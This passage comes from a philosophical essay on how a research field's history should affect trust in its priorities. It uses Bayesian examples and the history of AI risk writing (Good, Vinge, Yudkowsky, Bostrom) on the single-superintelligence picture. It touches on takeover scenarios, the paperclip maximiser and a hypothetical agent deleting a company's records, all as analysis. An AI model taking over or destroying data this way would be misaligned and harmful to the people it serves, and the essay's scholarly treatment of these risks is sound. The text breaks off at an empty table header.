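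Nyrup argues that we can often make reasonable predictions about which lines of research are more promising. This is a reply to a version of a more radical sceptical argument, that nobody can predict where research will lead and so all estimates of its value are worthless. Some readers find this version in the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. If nobody could estimate the value of research, neither critics nor defenders of the AI risk agenda could show whether it is well directed. Critics also estimate the value of questions they have chosen themselves, so an ethics researcher who calls for more ethics research needs an independent judge as much as anyone.

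Šešelja and colleagues distinguish between whether a choice is rational given the best current knowledge and whether the person reached it rationally. A researcher might take up the long shot because of a novel she read as a teenager, and it would still be worth 5 per unit of cost if the figures were right. But when the insiders say 50, the sceptic says 20 and nobody can test either number, it may help to know how the insiders arrived at theirs.

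## What a history can count as evidence for

Few people who choose what to study or fund see estimates like these. Students looking for a thesis topic and donors new to a field mostly go by what the field already does. They assume that a question matters if hundreds of able people work on it, and that if nobody does, somebody looked into it and found nothing worth doing. Both guesses are reasonable, but the field's history may give them reason to trust both less.

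### Attention as a sign of importance

In an invented example, a field could study 100 questions, of which 20 are important. The people in the field are good at spotting what matters, so they work on 80 per cent of the important questions and only 20 per cent of the unimportant ones, which makes 16 of each. A newcomer who picks one of these 32 at random has a 50 per cent chance of picking an important one. The other 68 questions include only 4 important ones, so a neglected question has about a 6 per cent chance of being important.

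Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(important | attention) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

Now suppose a critic traces how the field got its questions and finds that their importance had little influence. Perhaps the founders had read the same few books and the donors were their friends. She concludes that people in the field work on 60 per cent of the important questions and 50 per cent of the unimportant ones. If 20 of 100 questions are important, they work on 52, of which 12 (about 23 per cent) are important. Of the 48 they neglect, 8 (about 17 per cent) are important.

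| How attention relates to importance | Chance of attention if important | Chance of attention if unimportant | Chance that a favoured question is important | Chance that a neglected question is important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it closely | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Nearly blind to it | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Completely blind to it | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Tends to avoid it | 40% | 60% | 14% | 27% |

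Before the newcomer heard the history, a favoured question looked more than eight times as likely to be important as a neglected one. Now it looks only about 1.4 times as likely. But she still hasn't learned whether any particular question is important. A neglected question probably isn't, since its chance is only one in six.

If the attention a question gets doesn't depend at all on its importance, both figures return to 20 per cent, where the newcomer started before she noticed what anyone was working on. So a history of this kind can show that attention isn't evidence for the favoured question, but not that it is evidence against it. For that, the critic would have to show that people tended to avoid important questions, as a company might if the answers could reduce its sales. This is a more serious charge and needs its own evidence.

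If the newcomer thinks the critic's history is as likely to be wrong as right, she should average the first two rows. Important questions then have a 70 per cent chance of getting attention, and unimportant ones 35 per cent. A favoured question has a 33 per cent chance of being important, and a neglected one about 10 per cent.

Defenders of the field's priorities can use the same arithmetic. If they can show that the founders compared many questions carefully before choosing, then the attention a question gets is better evidence of its importance than the newcomer assumed. The philosopher Bernard Williams called histories that support what they explain "vindicatory".

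None of this commits the genetic fallacy, because a question's origin never counts directly for or against it. The origin only affects how much we should infer from people working on the question. The same goes for claims. Someone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe mainly because clever people believe it may have to reconsider when she learns how they came to believe it, but she wouldn't have to if she believed it because of experiments on AI systems.

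### What the critic has to show

The ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes said that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies because they were human, and that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods like horses. *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan 2019) uses his argument to illustrate "alethic indifference", the defect a belief has if it comes from a process that we have no independent reason to think leads to the truth. Most of us feel that Xenophanes has damaged the Greeks' case, though he hasn't shown that they were wrong, since the gods might happen to look human.

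Srinivasan, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone can turn this feeling into a proof that the believer lacks knowledge. Her example is a critic who tells her she is a feminist only because she had left-wing teachers. She can reply that she has reflected on women's experiences, including her own, and doesn't simply believe what she was taught. Whether we accept her description or the critic's depends on whether we already think feminism is true, so the critic assumes what he set out to prove.

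Disputes about research agendas can follow the same pattern. A critic says researchers study a single superintelligent agent because they belonged to certain online circles. The researchers say they read the arguments and found them convincing. Both accounts may be true, but the critic's fits figures like 60 and 50, while the researchers' fits figures like 80 and 20.

In this case the two sides can look for evidence that doesn't take the answer for granted. They can ask whether people from other circles took up the question after reading the same arguments, and whether researchers dropped questions when the case for them got worse. Kekulé's benzene ring would do well on such a test, because other chemists had their own reasons for accepting it, wherever he got the idea. So the critic has to explain why later researchers and funders took up the question, as well as where the founders got it.

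The explanation also has to apply to the particular question. In Oxford Public Philosophy's *Interview with Professor Amia Srinivasan*, Srinivasan says that philosophers face more competition for fewer decent jobs, so it makes strategic sense to concentrate on a single problem. That may well explain why a young philosopher sticks to one problem, but not why she chose that one, so it gives us little reason to think her problem is unimportant.

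A critic can't simply argue that every belief or priority with an accidental history is suspect, because her own beliefs and priorities have accidental histories too. Srinivasan points out that such critics need the principle that knowledge must come from a method that couldn't easily have led to error, and that this principle is itself more popular among people who recently studied philosophy at Oxford.

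Defenders who think the field chose the right question, but accept that the question's importance had little to do with the choice, have to believe that the field was lucky. Srinivasan calls this "genealogical luck", and she doesn't think that claiming it is absurd. William Paley, who believed that nature showed intelligent design, died before Charles Darwin was born. We know better because we were born later, and we can say exactly what Paley lacked. Defenders should be able to say something similar about the early writers on AI risk, for example that they had time to think about distant possibilities when university researchers didn't. If defenders can only say that these writers must have been lucky because the question matters, they have given us no new reason to think that it does.

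### Whether anybody looked

Defenders often say that nobody has made a good case for the neglected question. Whether that counts against the question depends on how hard people have tried. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, use probability theory to work out when the lack of an argument for a claim is evidence against it. They start from the fact that we usually don't know how many good arguments for the claim exist, including those that nobody has found yet. They then make two main assumptions:

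- The more good arguments there are, the more likely the claim is to be true.
- The more good arguments there are, the less likely we are to have found none.

Given these assumptions and a few technical conditions, finding no argument makes the claim less likely. But if nobody has looked, the second assumption fails and finding no argument isn't evidence against the claim, because we would have found nothing whether there were ten good arguments or none.

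Eva and Hartmann adapted their proof from one that Hartmann had published with Jan Sprenger and Richard Dawid. The earlier proof defends the kind of argument Dawid used for string theory, that nobody has found an alternative. That argument also depends on a search, since its premise is that scientists have failed to find an alternative "despite a lot of effort". Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, similarly conclude that some arguments from a lack of evidence are legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak.

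Eva and Hartmann also warn that someone who notices she has found no argument for a claim should usually ask whether she has found any against it. This applies to both sides. If nobody has argued that a question deserves research, probably nobody has argued that it doesn't, and a defender who mentions only the first fact is being selective.

History is especially useful for finding out whether anyone has looked into a question. Grant records, rejected applications and old conference programmes may show whether a field considered the question and turned it down or never considered it.

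Philosophers have asked the same thing about science as a whole. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious theories that the evidence of their time supported reasonably well. He sees no reason to think today's scientists are more imaginative, so he expects they are missing some too, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber reply that communities may search better than individuals, and that today's communities are larger and better connected than those of the past.

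Stanford answers that the biggest changes in how scientists work have narrowed what they explore. The gentlemen who did most of the science before the nineteenth century didn't depend on it for a living and could follow their own curiosity. Professional scientists depended on their colleagues' opinion of their work. After the Second World War, they also had to persuade a panel of colleagues to fund each project before starting it. Young scientists now often spend years on a senior colleague's programme. In 1980, researchers under 40 won more than half of the competitive awards from the US National Institutes of Health, but by 2003 their share had fallen below 17 per cent.

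This evidence is suggestive, but much of it is indirect. The figures on age show who gets the money, and Stanford has to infer that older scientists propose safer work. In one experiment, reviewers rated invented studies that supported conventional treatments higher than equally strong ones that supported unorthodox treatments, but they were judging results, not proposals. Stanford also quotes many complaints that the system is too cautious. Since rejected applicants will complain about any system, he gives particular weight to complaints from officials who ran the funding agencies. He admits that it is hard to weigh all this against the growing size and diversity of science.

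Rich patrons paid for some of the early science, and Stanford thinks they did little harm to its variety because each had his own tastes. He doesn't discuss AI risk research, but his history suggests that if one donor supplies much of a field's money, everyone has to suit the same tastes, even if that donor, like the early patrons, answers to no panel.

People who are confident in the field's present ideas may see no point in searching for others. Dellsén's *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* discusses Stanford's similar argument that people who think our best theories are roughly true have little reason to encourage scientists to look for radically different ones. One reply, based on Eva and Hartmann's reasoning, is that even confident defenders have something to gain, because the present ideas gain support if researchers search seriously and find nothing better.

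### What a framing does

A history can also help us understand what effects an idea has, whether or not it is true. Srinivasan finds this interest in the work of Friedrich Nietzsche, Michel Foucault and the historian Samuel Moyn, who writes about human rights. Moyn suggests that talk of human rights helped Western governments justify intervening in former colonies, and that it left room for inequality to grow because it was concerned only with everyone having enough. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that this blames an ideal for people's failure to live up to it. Srinivasan replies that Moyn isn't blaming the ideal but examining what people have used it for, so that we stop treating human rights as the whole of global justice. A reader could accept Moyn's account and still believe in human rights.

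Srinivasan uses the word "worldmaking" for changing the world by changing how we describe it. One of her examples is the campaign to replace the word "prostitute" with "sex worker". Once we think of a woman as a worker, it seems out of place to ask whether she would do this if nobody paid her, and natural to ask whether the law protects her rights at work. Similarly, if researchers stopped picturing one powerful machine and pictured thousands of systems trading with each other, they would probably spend less time asking about the machine's goals and more asking about the rules the systems trade under.

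According to Srinivasan, a history can guide such a change if it tells us which people and institutions established the old description, because other people may then be able to replace it. She doesn't think this is easy, since the new description has to win over people who will lose from it, and the old arrangements may continue under a new name.

The claim that an idea serves somebody's interests also needs more support than it seems to. If nobody introduced the idea for that purpose, the critic has to explain how its effects kept it in use, and Srinivasan leaves open how that happens in a society. A critic who says that the picture of a single powerful machine suits the AI companies needs an explanation of this kind.

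Many genealogies, as philosophers call histories of ideas and practices, either reassure us about a practice or discredit it. In *On possibilising genealogy*, Lorenzini (2020) argues that Foucault's later work also does something he calls possibilising: it describes people who resisted and tried to live or think differently. Foucault wrote, for example, about women diagnosed with hysteria who fought doctors' attempts to treat their bodies as a medical matter. Lorenzini thinks that if people actually tried an alternative, we have a better reason to believe that we could too than if we are only told that things could have been otherwise.

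For a research agenda, this means looking for people who asked the questions it left out. A critic who finds an old paper on how AI systems interact that nobody followed up has an example of what else researchers could have worked on, and perhaps a method and some early results.

Lorenzini goes further and says that such histories commit us to carrying on the struggle, although they don't tell us how. A reviewer for the journal asked whether neo-Nazis could then write a history that committed its readers to the cause of the defeated Nazis. Lorenzini answers that they couldn't, because their history presupposes a group that shuts other people out, whereas the groups he has in mind stay open. That may be a good reason to reject the neo-Nazis, but it means that a cause isn't worth taking up just because it lost. The same is true of abandoned research, much of which probably deserved to be abandoned.

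### The objection from direct study

A defender could accept nearly all of this and still call the history a waste of time. If a funder wants to know whether a question matters, she should study the question. Once she has studied it thoroughly, it doesn't matter how many other people work on it, and so it doesn't matter why they do. Probability theorists would say that her study "screens off" the attention:

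P(important | study, attention) = P(important | study)

Likewise, the engineer who tests the boiler with a meter has no use for the salesman's opinion.

This is correct only for a study that settles the matter, and few studies of a question's importance do. Suppose the funder commissions a quick review, which has an 80 per cent chance of calling an important question important and a 20 per cent chance of calling an unimportant one important. A favourable review raises her probability that a neglected question is important from 6 per cent to 20 per cent if she trusted the field's attention, and from 17 per cent to 44 per cent if she accepts the critic's history. The history would make less difference if the review were more reliable.

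The critic's best reply is that nobody has studied the merits of the questions that nobody asks. All the funder knows about those questions is that the field hasn't asked them, and she can't review everything, so the history may affect which reviews she pays for. Suppose a thorough review costs 1 unit and discovering an important question is worth 10. If the chance of discovering one is 6 per cent, the review has an expected value of 0.6, so she wouldn't pay for it. If the chance is 17 per cent, the expected value is 1.7, so she would.

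People who judge a claim directly can also be misled if nobody has written down the other side. One example is fast take-off, the idea that AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the arguments for it in the early 2000s had significant gaps, because its supporters hadn't yet addressed many possible counterarguments. When other people later published arguments for a slower take-off, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to that view. A careful reader in 2005 could have studied everything in print and still been too confident. The new arguments eventually changed people's minds, whereas a history of the old ones could only have warned her that some might be missing.

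The weakness in this reply is that there are far too many unasked questions, and the critic's history makes all of them look more promising, even the silly ones. The example assumed that one question in five was important. If one in a hundred is, the same history raises the probability that a neglected question is important only from about 0.25 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The review would then be worth 0.08, and the funder shouldn't pay for it. So the critic needs some reason, independent of the field's history, to think her question is promising. If she has one, she can make a good case for a small grant to find out more, but not yet for asking anyone to stop their current work.

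## How a set of true claims can mislead

Many capable people can miss a promising question without getting any facts wrong. Philosophers have described several ways in which people whose beliefs are all true can still end up with a mistaken picture of what matters.

### The comparison hidden in a question

According to a well-known story, a priest asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." The story is apocryphal, as Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* points out, but it shows how a true answer can miss the point. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than making an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than corner shops.

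The philosopher Alan Garfinkel uses this story in *Forms of explanation* (1981). In Bas van Fraassen's terms, the priest and the robber had different contrast classes, the sets of alternatives implicit in a question.

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, deletes a company's customer records. An investigator who asks why the agent deleted the records rather than leaving them alone might find that it misread an instruction. If she asks why this company lost its records when a competitor using the same agent didn't, she might find that the competitor never gave the agent permission to delete anything. Both findings are true, but investigators who only compare what an agent did with what it should have done will collect many facts about agents and few about companies, and their readers will naturally want better agents.

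A reader can check a question for an unstated comparison by finishing it with the words "rather than". The check doesn't show which comparison to make, because that depends on the reader's purpose. Sutton's comparison, between robbing banks and robbing other places, would suit a bank manager deciding where to put guards, while the priest's, between robbing and not robbing, would suit someone trying to persuade Sutton to stop.

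### Answers a question rules out

A question can also exclude the correct answer. *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions* (Lloyd 2015) gives an example from the study of behaviour, where many biologists begin by asking, "What is the function of this trait?" In this sense, a trait's function is what it did for an animal's ancestors that caused natural selection to spread it. The function of an anteater's long tongue is to reach more ants. But a trait may instead be a side effect of something useful, or a leftover from an ancestor's body plan. Men have nipples because women need them and male and female embryos start out with the same body plan.

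A biologist who asks whether a trait has a function can answer no, but if she asks what its function is, every acceptable answer names one, and "none" sounds like giving up. In 1983 the biologist Ernst Mayr argued that biologists should first try to explain a trait by natural selection and attribute it to chance only after all such attempts had failed. Lloyd doubts that they ever reach that point, because someone can always propose another function.

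Lloyd also argues that the question biologists ask affects which evidence they notice. Her main case is the female orgasm. She favours an explanation that the anthropologist Donald Symons proposed in 1979, that it is a by-product of selection for the male orgasm, because the tissues involved have the same origin in the embryo. By 2015 she had collected evidence from 35 studies covering 141,229 women. Symons had already devoted a chapter to the evidence, yet when the biologist Stephen Jay Gould publicised the explanation in 1987, the psychologist Donald Dewsbury replied that such matters should be "studied, not asserted or denied a priori". David Barash, who also writes about evolution, called it the "null hypothesis", the default if no other explanation succeeds. Biologists who treat the by-product explanation as a default look only at how well its rivals are doing, and not for evidence in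 its favour.

Lloyd is defending her own view here, and her opponents could say that they looked at the evidence and found it weak. Paul Andrews and colleagues, whom she criticises, accept that the by-product explanation may be correct, but say that nobody can establish it without first looking for signs of a function and finding none. Under this rule, though, researchers can't accept a by-product explanation until every functional explanation has failed, even though a trait can have several causes.

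Lloyd's most useful point for critics of a research agenda is that people can ask different questions in the same words. Two biologists may both ask, "Does this trait have a function?" when one of them would never accept "no" as an answer. To tell them apart, we have to see which answers each is willing to consider. Similarly, AI risk researchers could ask at every conference whether anyone should build a superintelligent machine, while their funders paid only for work that assumed someone would.

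### What a true catalogue leaves out

In 1995 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that a body of true statements can be biased by what it omits. For example, a biography that reported all of a man's lies and none of his kindnesses could be accurate and still give a false idea of him. The biographer would probably know that his account was one-sided, but a collection of findings can become just as lopsided when everyone honestly reports what they find.

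Suppose a chemical plant has two hazards, leaks and fires, and each can start in ten ways. Engineers carry out nine studies of leaks and one of fires. Every study is sound, and each time the engineers find one new cause and add it to a catalogue.

| | Leaks | Fires |
|---|---|---|
| Causes that exist | 10 | 10 |
| Studies | 9 | 1 |
| Causes in the catalogue | 9 | 1 |
| Causes found per study | 1 | 1 |
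| Causes still unknown | 1 | 9 |

The plant has as many causes of fire as of leaks, and the catalogue lists nine causes of leaks for every cause of fire only because of how the engineers spent their time. A manager who reads it could easily conclude that leaks are the greater danger. If he fixes everything in the catalogue, and all the causes were equally likely to produce an accident, nine out of ten of the remaining accidents will be fires.

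The catalogue is also a poor guide to what the engineers should study next. If a study is equally likely to find any of a hazard's ten causes, another study of leaks has a 10 per cent chance of finding a new cause, while another study of fires has a 90 per cent chance. If the plant's owners pay for ten more studies and divide them in proportion to the entries, nine will again be on leaks and only one on fires, so the catalogue will then contain at most two of the ten causes of fire.

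Printing the number of studies beside the entries would help, because readers could then see that the engineers found one cause per study for each hazard. Readers still couldn't conclude that fires are as dangerous as leaks, because a single study could easily find one cause whether fires had one cause or a thousand. They could conclude only that nobody had studied fires enough to know. The engineers may also have been right to concentrate on leaks, for instance if a leak could poison the nearest town and a fire would only burn down a shed.

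Lists of AI dangers can grow in the same way. If nearly all researchers study how a single system goes wrong, nearly all the known failures will be failures of single systems, no matter how often groups of systems fail.

People who learn only true facts about the same thing can also end up with opposed views. *Ideological Bayesians* describes the fans and critics of a man named Polder. His fans notice when he is insightful, his critics notice when he is aggressive, and both groups are correct about what they notice. Everyone revises their opinions exactly as probability theory requires, but because the two groups ask different questions about what he does, neither gets the overall picture right.

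### What comes to mind

The plant's manager didn't know about the other causes of fire, but people may also know all the relevant facts and pay too little attention to some of them. Something is salient if we notice it, remember it and think of it easily. Whiteley (2022), in *Harmful salience perspectives*, imagines a journalist who has to report one drawback and one benefit of Brexit, and who drafts two articles that differ only in which of these is the headline. Readers of the article that leads with the drawback will tend to remember the drawback.

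Whiteley points out that attention, unlike belief, can't be true or false. A person may believe that her successes deserve more thought than her worries and still dwell on her worries. Munton (2021), in *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, argues that some prejudice consists entirely in which information comes to mind most easily. On this account, a prejudiced person needn't believe anything false about a group. The fault is that her knowledge is "unduly organised" around the group, as when she knows a great deal about her neighbours but always thinks first of their religion. According to Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, institutions may be prejudiced in a similar way even when all their factual beliefs are correct.

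Researchers can know about a risk and still neglect it. When critics complain that AI risk researchers neglect what happens when many systems interact, a common defence is that everybody in the field knows it could be dangerous. That may be true, but the critics' complaint is that researchers don't think of it when they choose a thesis topic or write a call for grant applications. Telling researchers about the danger again won't help much if they already agree. In Whiteley's account, attention is largely a matter of habit, which people can change over time but often can't control in the moment.

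Whiteley also describes an experiment in which Susanne Bruckmüller and colleagues asked some people how women lead differently from men, and others how men lead differently from women. People whose question named women first were more likely to endorse stereotypes about both sexes. According to Whiteley, the group named first becomes the thing to explain, and the other becomes the standard for comparison. In the question "How do AI systems depart from their developers' intentions?", the developers' intentions are similarly the standard. Researchers who work on this question every day may seldom ask how those intentions depart from what everyone else needs. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because experts who have thought about a subject for years may be less sensitive to word order.

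Both philosophers need some way of deciding how much attention a thing deserves. Whiteley mostly discusses people and appeals to respect for them, so someone talking to a woman should give more attention to what she says than to her clothes. For a research agenda, the standard could be expected benefit per unit of resources.

### Finding what a question takes for granted

The political scientist Carol Bacchi developed a method for uncovering the assumptions behind government policies. Bacchi (2012) explains in *Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach* that the method starts from the proposed solution, because what people propose to do shows what they think needs to change. If a government offers women training to improve their chances of promotion, it implies that the obstacle is their lack of training, not managers who prefer men.

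Bacchi asks six questions about a policy and then applies them to her own proposals. She says that they work on theories too. For a research question, they reduce to the following steps:

1. Start from the solution people are looking for, and work out what problem it implies.
2. List what they have to assume for that to be the problem.
3. Find out how they came to see it this way, and who defends or disputes this view.
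4. Look for what they leave out and for other ways to pose the problem.
5. Ask what people do, or fail to do, because they pose it this way.
6. Put your own alternative through the same steps.

In *Governing AI*, a post on her website, Bacchi describes how Bao-Chau Pham and Sarah Davies applied her questions to the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into categories by risk. Working backwards from the categories, Pham and Davies found that the law rests on the ideas that Europe needs AI to be productive and that some AI threatens citizens' rights. They then asked whether "citizens" includes migrants.

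The same steps work on the question "How do we align a superintelligent AI with human values?" The solution people want is a machine with the right values, so the problem must be that the machine would otherwise have the wrong ones. For step 2, we can take the question a few words at a time.

| Words | What they take for granted | What they leave aside |
|---|---|---|
| "How" | Someone can do it, and only the method is missing | Is it possible, and should anyone build the machine? |
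| "do we" | Some group can decide and act together | Who decides, and what if rival companies disagree? |
| "align" | The machine has goals, and wrong goals are the danger | What if people misuse a machine that obeys them? |
| "a" | Researchers can study one machine on its own | What happens when many systems deal with each other? |
| "superintelligent" | The most important danger comes from machines far more capable than people | What could weaker systems do? |
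| "AI" | The machine is the thing to change | Should companies or laws change instead? |
| "with human values" | People share enough values for a machine to follow | Whose values, when people disagree? |

Step 3 leads to the few writers who first pictured one superintelligent machine. For step 4, the right-hand column lists questions researchers could ask instead. Step 5 is harder because we would need to know what researchers would have done had they started from another question. The wording probably makes it easier to see what a computer scientist could contribute than what a lawyer or an economist could.

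Bacchi also suggests looking out for terms that hide a further problem. Her example is "alcohol problems", which the World Health Organization uses for a wide range of medical and social conditions. "Human values" may be a similar term, since it covers things as different as not wanting to die and disagreeing about taxes.

An assumption on this list may be correct, or a sensible simplification. Alignment researchers also often work on narrower problems that don't require people to agree about values, such as getting an existing system to do what its developers intend. Lloyd's advice about looking for live answers also applies here. Yudkowsky, at least, wants an indefinite pause in AI research, so "don't build it" is a live answer for him.

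Step 6 keeps the critic from assuming that her own question is neutral. Suppose she asks instead, "How do we prevent harm when thousands of AI systems from competing firms interact?" She assumes that there will be many systems, that the firms will keep competing, and that somebody can make rules for all of them. She may also be assuming that each system does roughly what its owner wants, which alignment researchers doubt.

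Bacchi doesn't want her questions used as a formula, and she would probably object to part of this use of them. She thinks there are no problems as such, only ways of representing them, though she denies that this makes all accounts equally good. A critic who says that researchers have misjudged what matters assumes there is a fact about what matters. The critic can still use Bacchi's questions without accepting her view that there are no problems as such.

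### When selection is harmless

Defenders of AI risk research can reply that all inquiry is selective, and a question that left nothing out would be useless. If selectivity were a fault in itself, the questions critics prefer would have the same fault.

They can add that researchers sometimes learn a lot by persisting with one kind of question. Lloyd herself gives the example of glass frogs. Biologists explained the green of tree frogs as camouflage among leaves, but glass frogs produce the colour differently, and some biologists wanted to know what advantage this gave them. Under infrared light, ordinary tree frogs stood out against the leaves, while glass frogs matched them. Glass frogs share their range with pit vipers, which hunt by sensing infrared. The biologists would have missed this if they had stopped at their first good explanation, though Lloyd admits that neither side has a definite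 rule for when to stop.

Bausman (2022), in *The Role of Starting Points to Order Investigation*, accepts Lloyd's criticism of particular biologists but thinks she goes too far in rejecting their whole approach. He compares two groups of ecologists who study why some species are common and others rare. Competitionists start from competition between species, while neutralists start from other processes, such as chance births and deaths. Each group builds a model from its favoured processes and compares it with counts of real species. If the model fits badly, both groups turn to the processes they left out, either concluding that these are important or adding them to the model.

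Bausman's ecologists suggest a way to tell harmless selection from a misleading framing. Selection is harmless if people know roughly what they left out and would consider it if their results gave them reason to. It misleads when they treat the part they selected as the whole, as the plant's manager did, or when no result could lead them to consider the rest. Lloyd makes this last criticism of biologists who always look for functions.

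Researchers can specialise without misleading anyone. Some engineers can study only leaks, for example, but this becomes a problem if they also help decide which studies of fires to fund and judge each proposal by what it would teach them about leaks. Lloyd rejects specialisation as a defence of the biologists she criticises because, in her view, they also misjudge the evidence for other explanations.

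Suppose an alignment researcher studies one system because one is simpler than a thousand. She says so in her papers and names a result that would make her change course, such as several systems that each behave well alone but do damage together. Her choice is harmless, even if her question turns out to be less important than she thought. But a funder may correctly observe that researchers have documented few failures caused by interactions between systems, and be misled into concluding that such interactions can't matter much.

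People may sincerely say that they would change course and then never do it. Lloyd suspects biologists of giving other explanations only "lip service" in this way. So a critic should look for cases where the results called for a change and check whether anyone made one. She also has to meet the same standard. If she lists the questions that researchers missed because they pictured a single machine, but leaves out the ones that the picture helped them ask, her list is selective in the same way as the plant's catalogue.

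## Where the single superintelligent agent came from

Critics often tell the history of AI risk research roughly like this: a few futurists who loved science fiction imagined one godlike machine, and researchers have been studying that machine ever since. The story suits an origin critique so well that it needs checking. It makes at least four claims that the early texts could contradict:

- The early writers pictured only one machine.
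- They gave no argument for expecting only one.
- Nobody in their circle disagreed.
- The people who followed them worked mostly on the one machine.

For each text we can ask what part the single machine plays in the argument. It is a conclusion if the author gives reasons to expect only one. It is a simplification if the author discusses one for convenience and the argument would work as well for many. It is a starting point if the author assumes there will be only one without saying why.

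### Good's oracles

The British mathematician I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and later writers call the process recursive self-improvement. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

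Good went on to say, in two sentences, that people seldom made this point outside science fiction and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. The blog post *Good 1964*, on flyingpenguin, includes both sentences. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge cut them when he quoted the passage in 1993, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) also ends its quotation just before them. A critic who relied on the usual quotation would miss some of the best evidence for the influence of fiction, as well as the opening sentence of Good's paper, which says that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

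Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already discussed how many machines there might be. He expected several, which would communicate so quickly that they could act as one. If the links were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". But he thought there should eventually be only one, controlled by the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed, the machines would hold a summit conference and decide to merge. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

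One of the earliest texts in the tradition starts with many machines and recommends having a single machine instead, to avoid the dangers of having many.

### Vinge and the rational agent

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He described four ways it might happen: a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become linked to computers closely enough to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He suspected that enhancing people would be much easier than building a mind from nothing.

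Vinge did not expect a fixed number of minds either. He thought the most advanced beings would copy and merge parts of themselves, so the idea of separate, unchanging minds would no longer fit. He also thought competition between people made superhuman intelligence unavoidable, since a country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. But he remarked that people who talked about creating superhuman intelligence were "usually imagining an AI project". If he was right, the picture that critics complain about was already common in 1993, at least in the way people talked.

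Around the same time, AI textbooks were teaching students to think in terms of agents. In the best known, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A rational agent takes the action it can expect to score best on some performance measure. The definition applies to any number of agents, but the simplest case has only one, and treats any others as part of its environment.

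Burden and colleagues say that in the 2000s, writers on AI risk began to use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. They see this as part of the general trend in AI research towards rational agents.

### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the singleton

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to build a safe superintelligence himself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he argued that an AI might pass the human level very quickly, because it could improve its own design and add hardware. He therefore called it "conservative" to assume that nobody could restrain it by force, much as an engineer designs a bridge for the heaviest lorry. In a passage that Burden and colleagues quote, he inferred from this speed that the first AI to improve itself past the human level would, at least potentially, have "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

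The worst-case assumption is reasonable, but it covers only one danger. An AI that would be safe if nothing could stop it might still do damage in a world full of other AIs that it couldn't control.

Yudkowsky knew that the kind of AI people imagine affects the questions they ask. He observed that someone who imagines an AI running a city's traffic will define friendliness differently from someone who imagines a superintelligence running a solar system. He wanted a design that would behave well in either role, but both of his examples have only one AI.

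Bostrom's best-known example also has only one superintelligent agent. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He was arguing that a very intelligent machine needn't share human motives, and a single example is enough to show that.

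Elsewhere in the paper Bostrom does argue that there might be only one superintelligence. Software is easy to copy, so artificial minds could soon exist "in great numbers", but it might be more efficient to concentrate the computing power in one. The step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" have no rival. His definition also supports this conclusion. Several networked computers could count as a superintelligence, but companies and the scientific community can't, because their parts are too loosely connected to form one intellect. The idea of a machine with one fixed goal came partly from his advice to designers, which was to give the machine a single explicit top goal because it would then have no reason to change it.

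*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a moral code that everybody enforced. A singleton could also contain many independent agents with different aims. A critic who treats "singleton" as another word for a single AI has therefore misread Bostrom.

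Bostrom thought that a singleton could prevent arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, and harmful paths of evolution. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) had already described how uncontrolled competition could gradually eliminate the kinds of being we care about. Bostrom also gave the case against a singleton. If one state goes bad, other states can overtake it or take in its refugees, but a bad singleton would have no other states outside it to do this. He thought a singleton would probably form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international bodies.

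Bostrom and Good both considered what many competing agents might do, and both treated the danger as a reason to want a single authority. In these texts they say much less about how to make a world of many machines safe if nobody unites them. A critic of their priorities has a stronger case if she points to this imbalance than if she claims that they never considered more than one machine.

### Why a fast takeoff favours one machine

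Whether self-improvement leads to a single dominant machine depends mostly on speed. Suppose a machine takes a year to design a successor that works twice as fast, and each successor designs another that is twice as fast again. A rival firm starts the same process six months later. Whether the rival can catch up depends on how much harder each design is than the last.

| Difficulty of each design | Time for ten designs | Leader's greatest speed advantage over the rival |
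|---|---|---|
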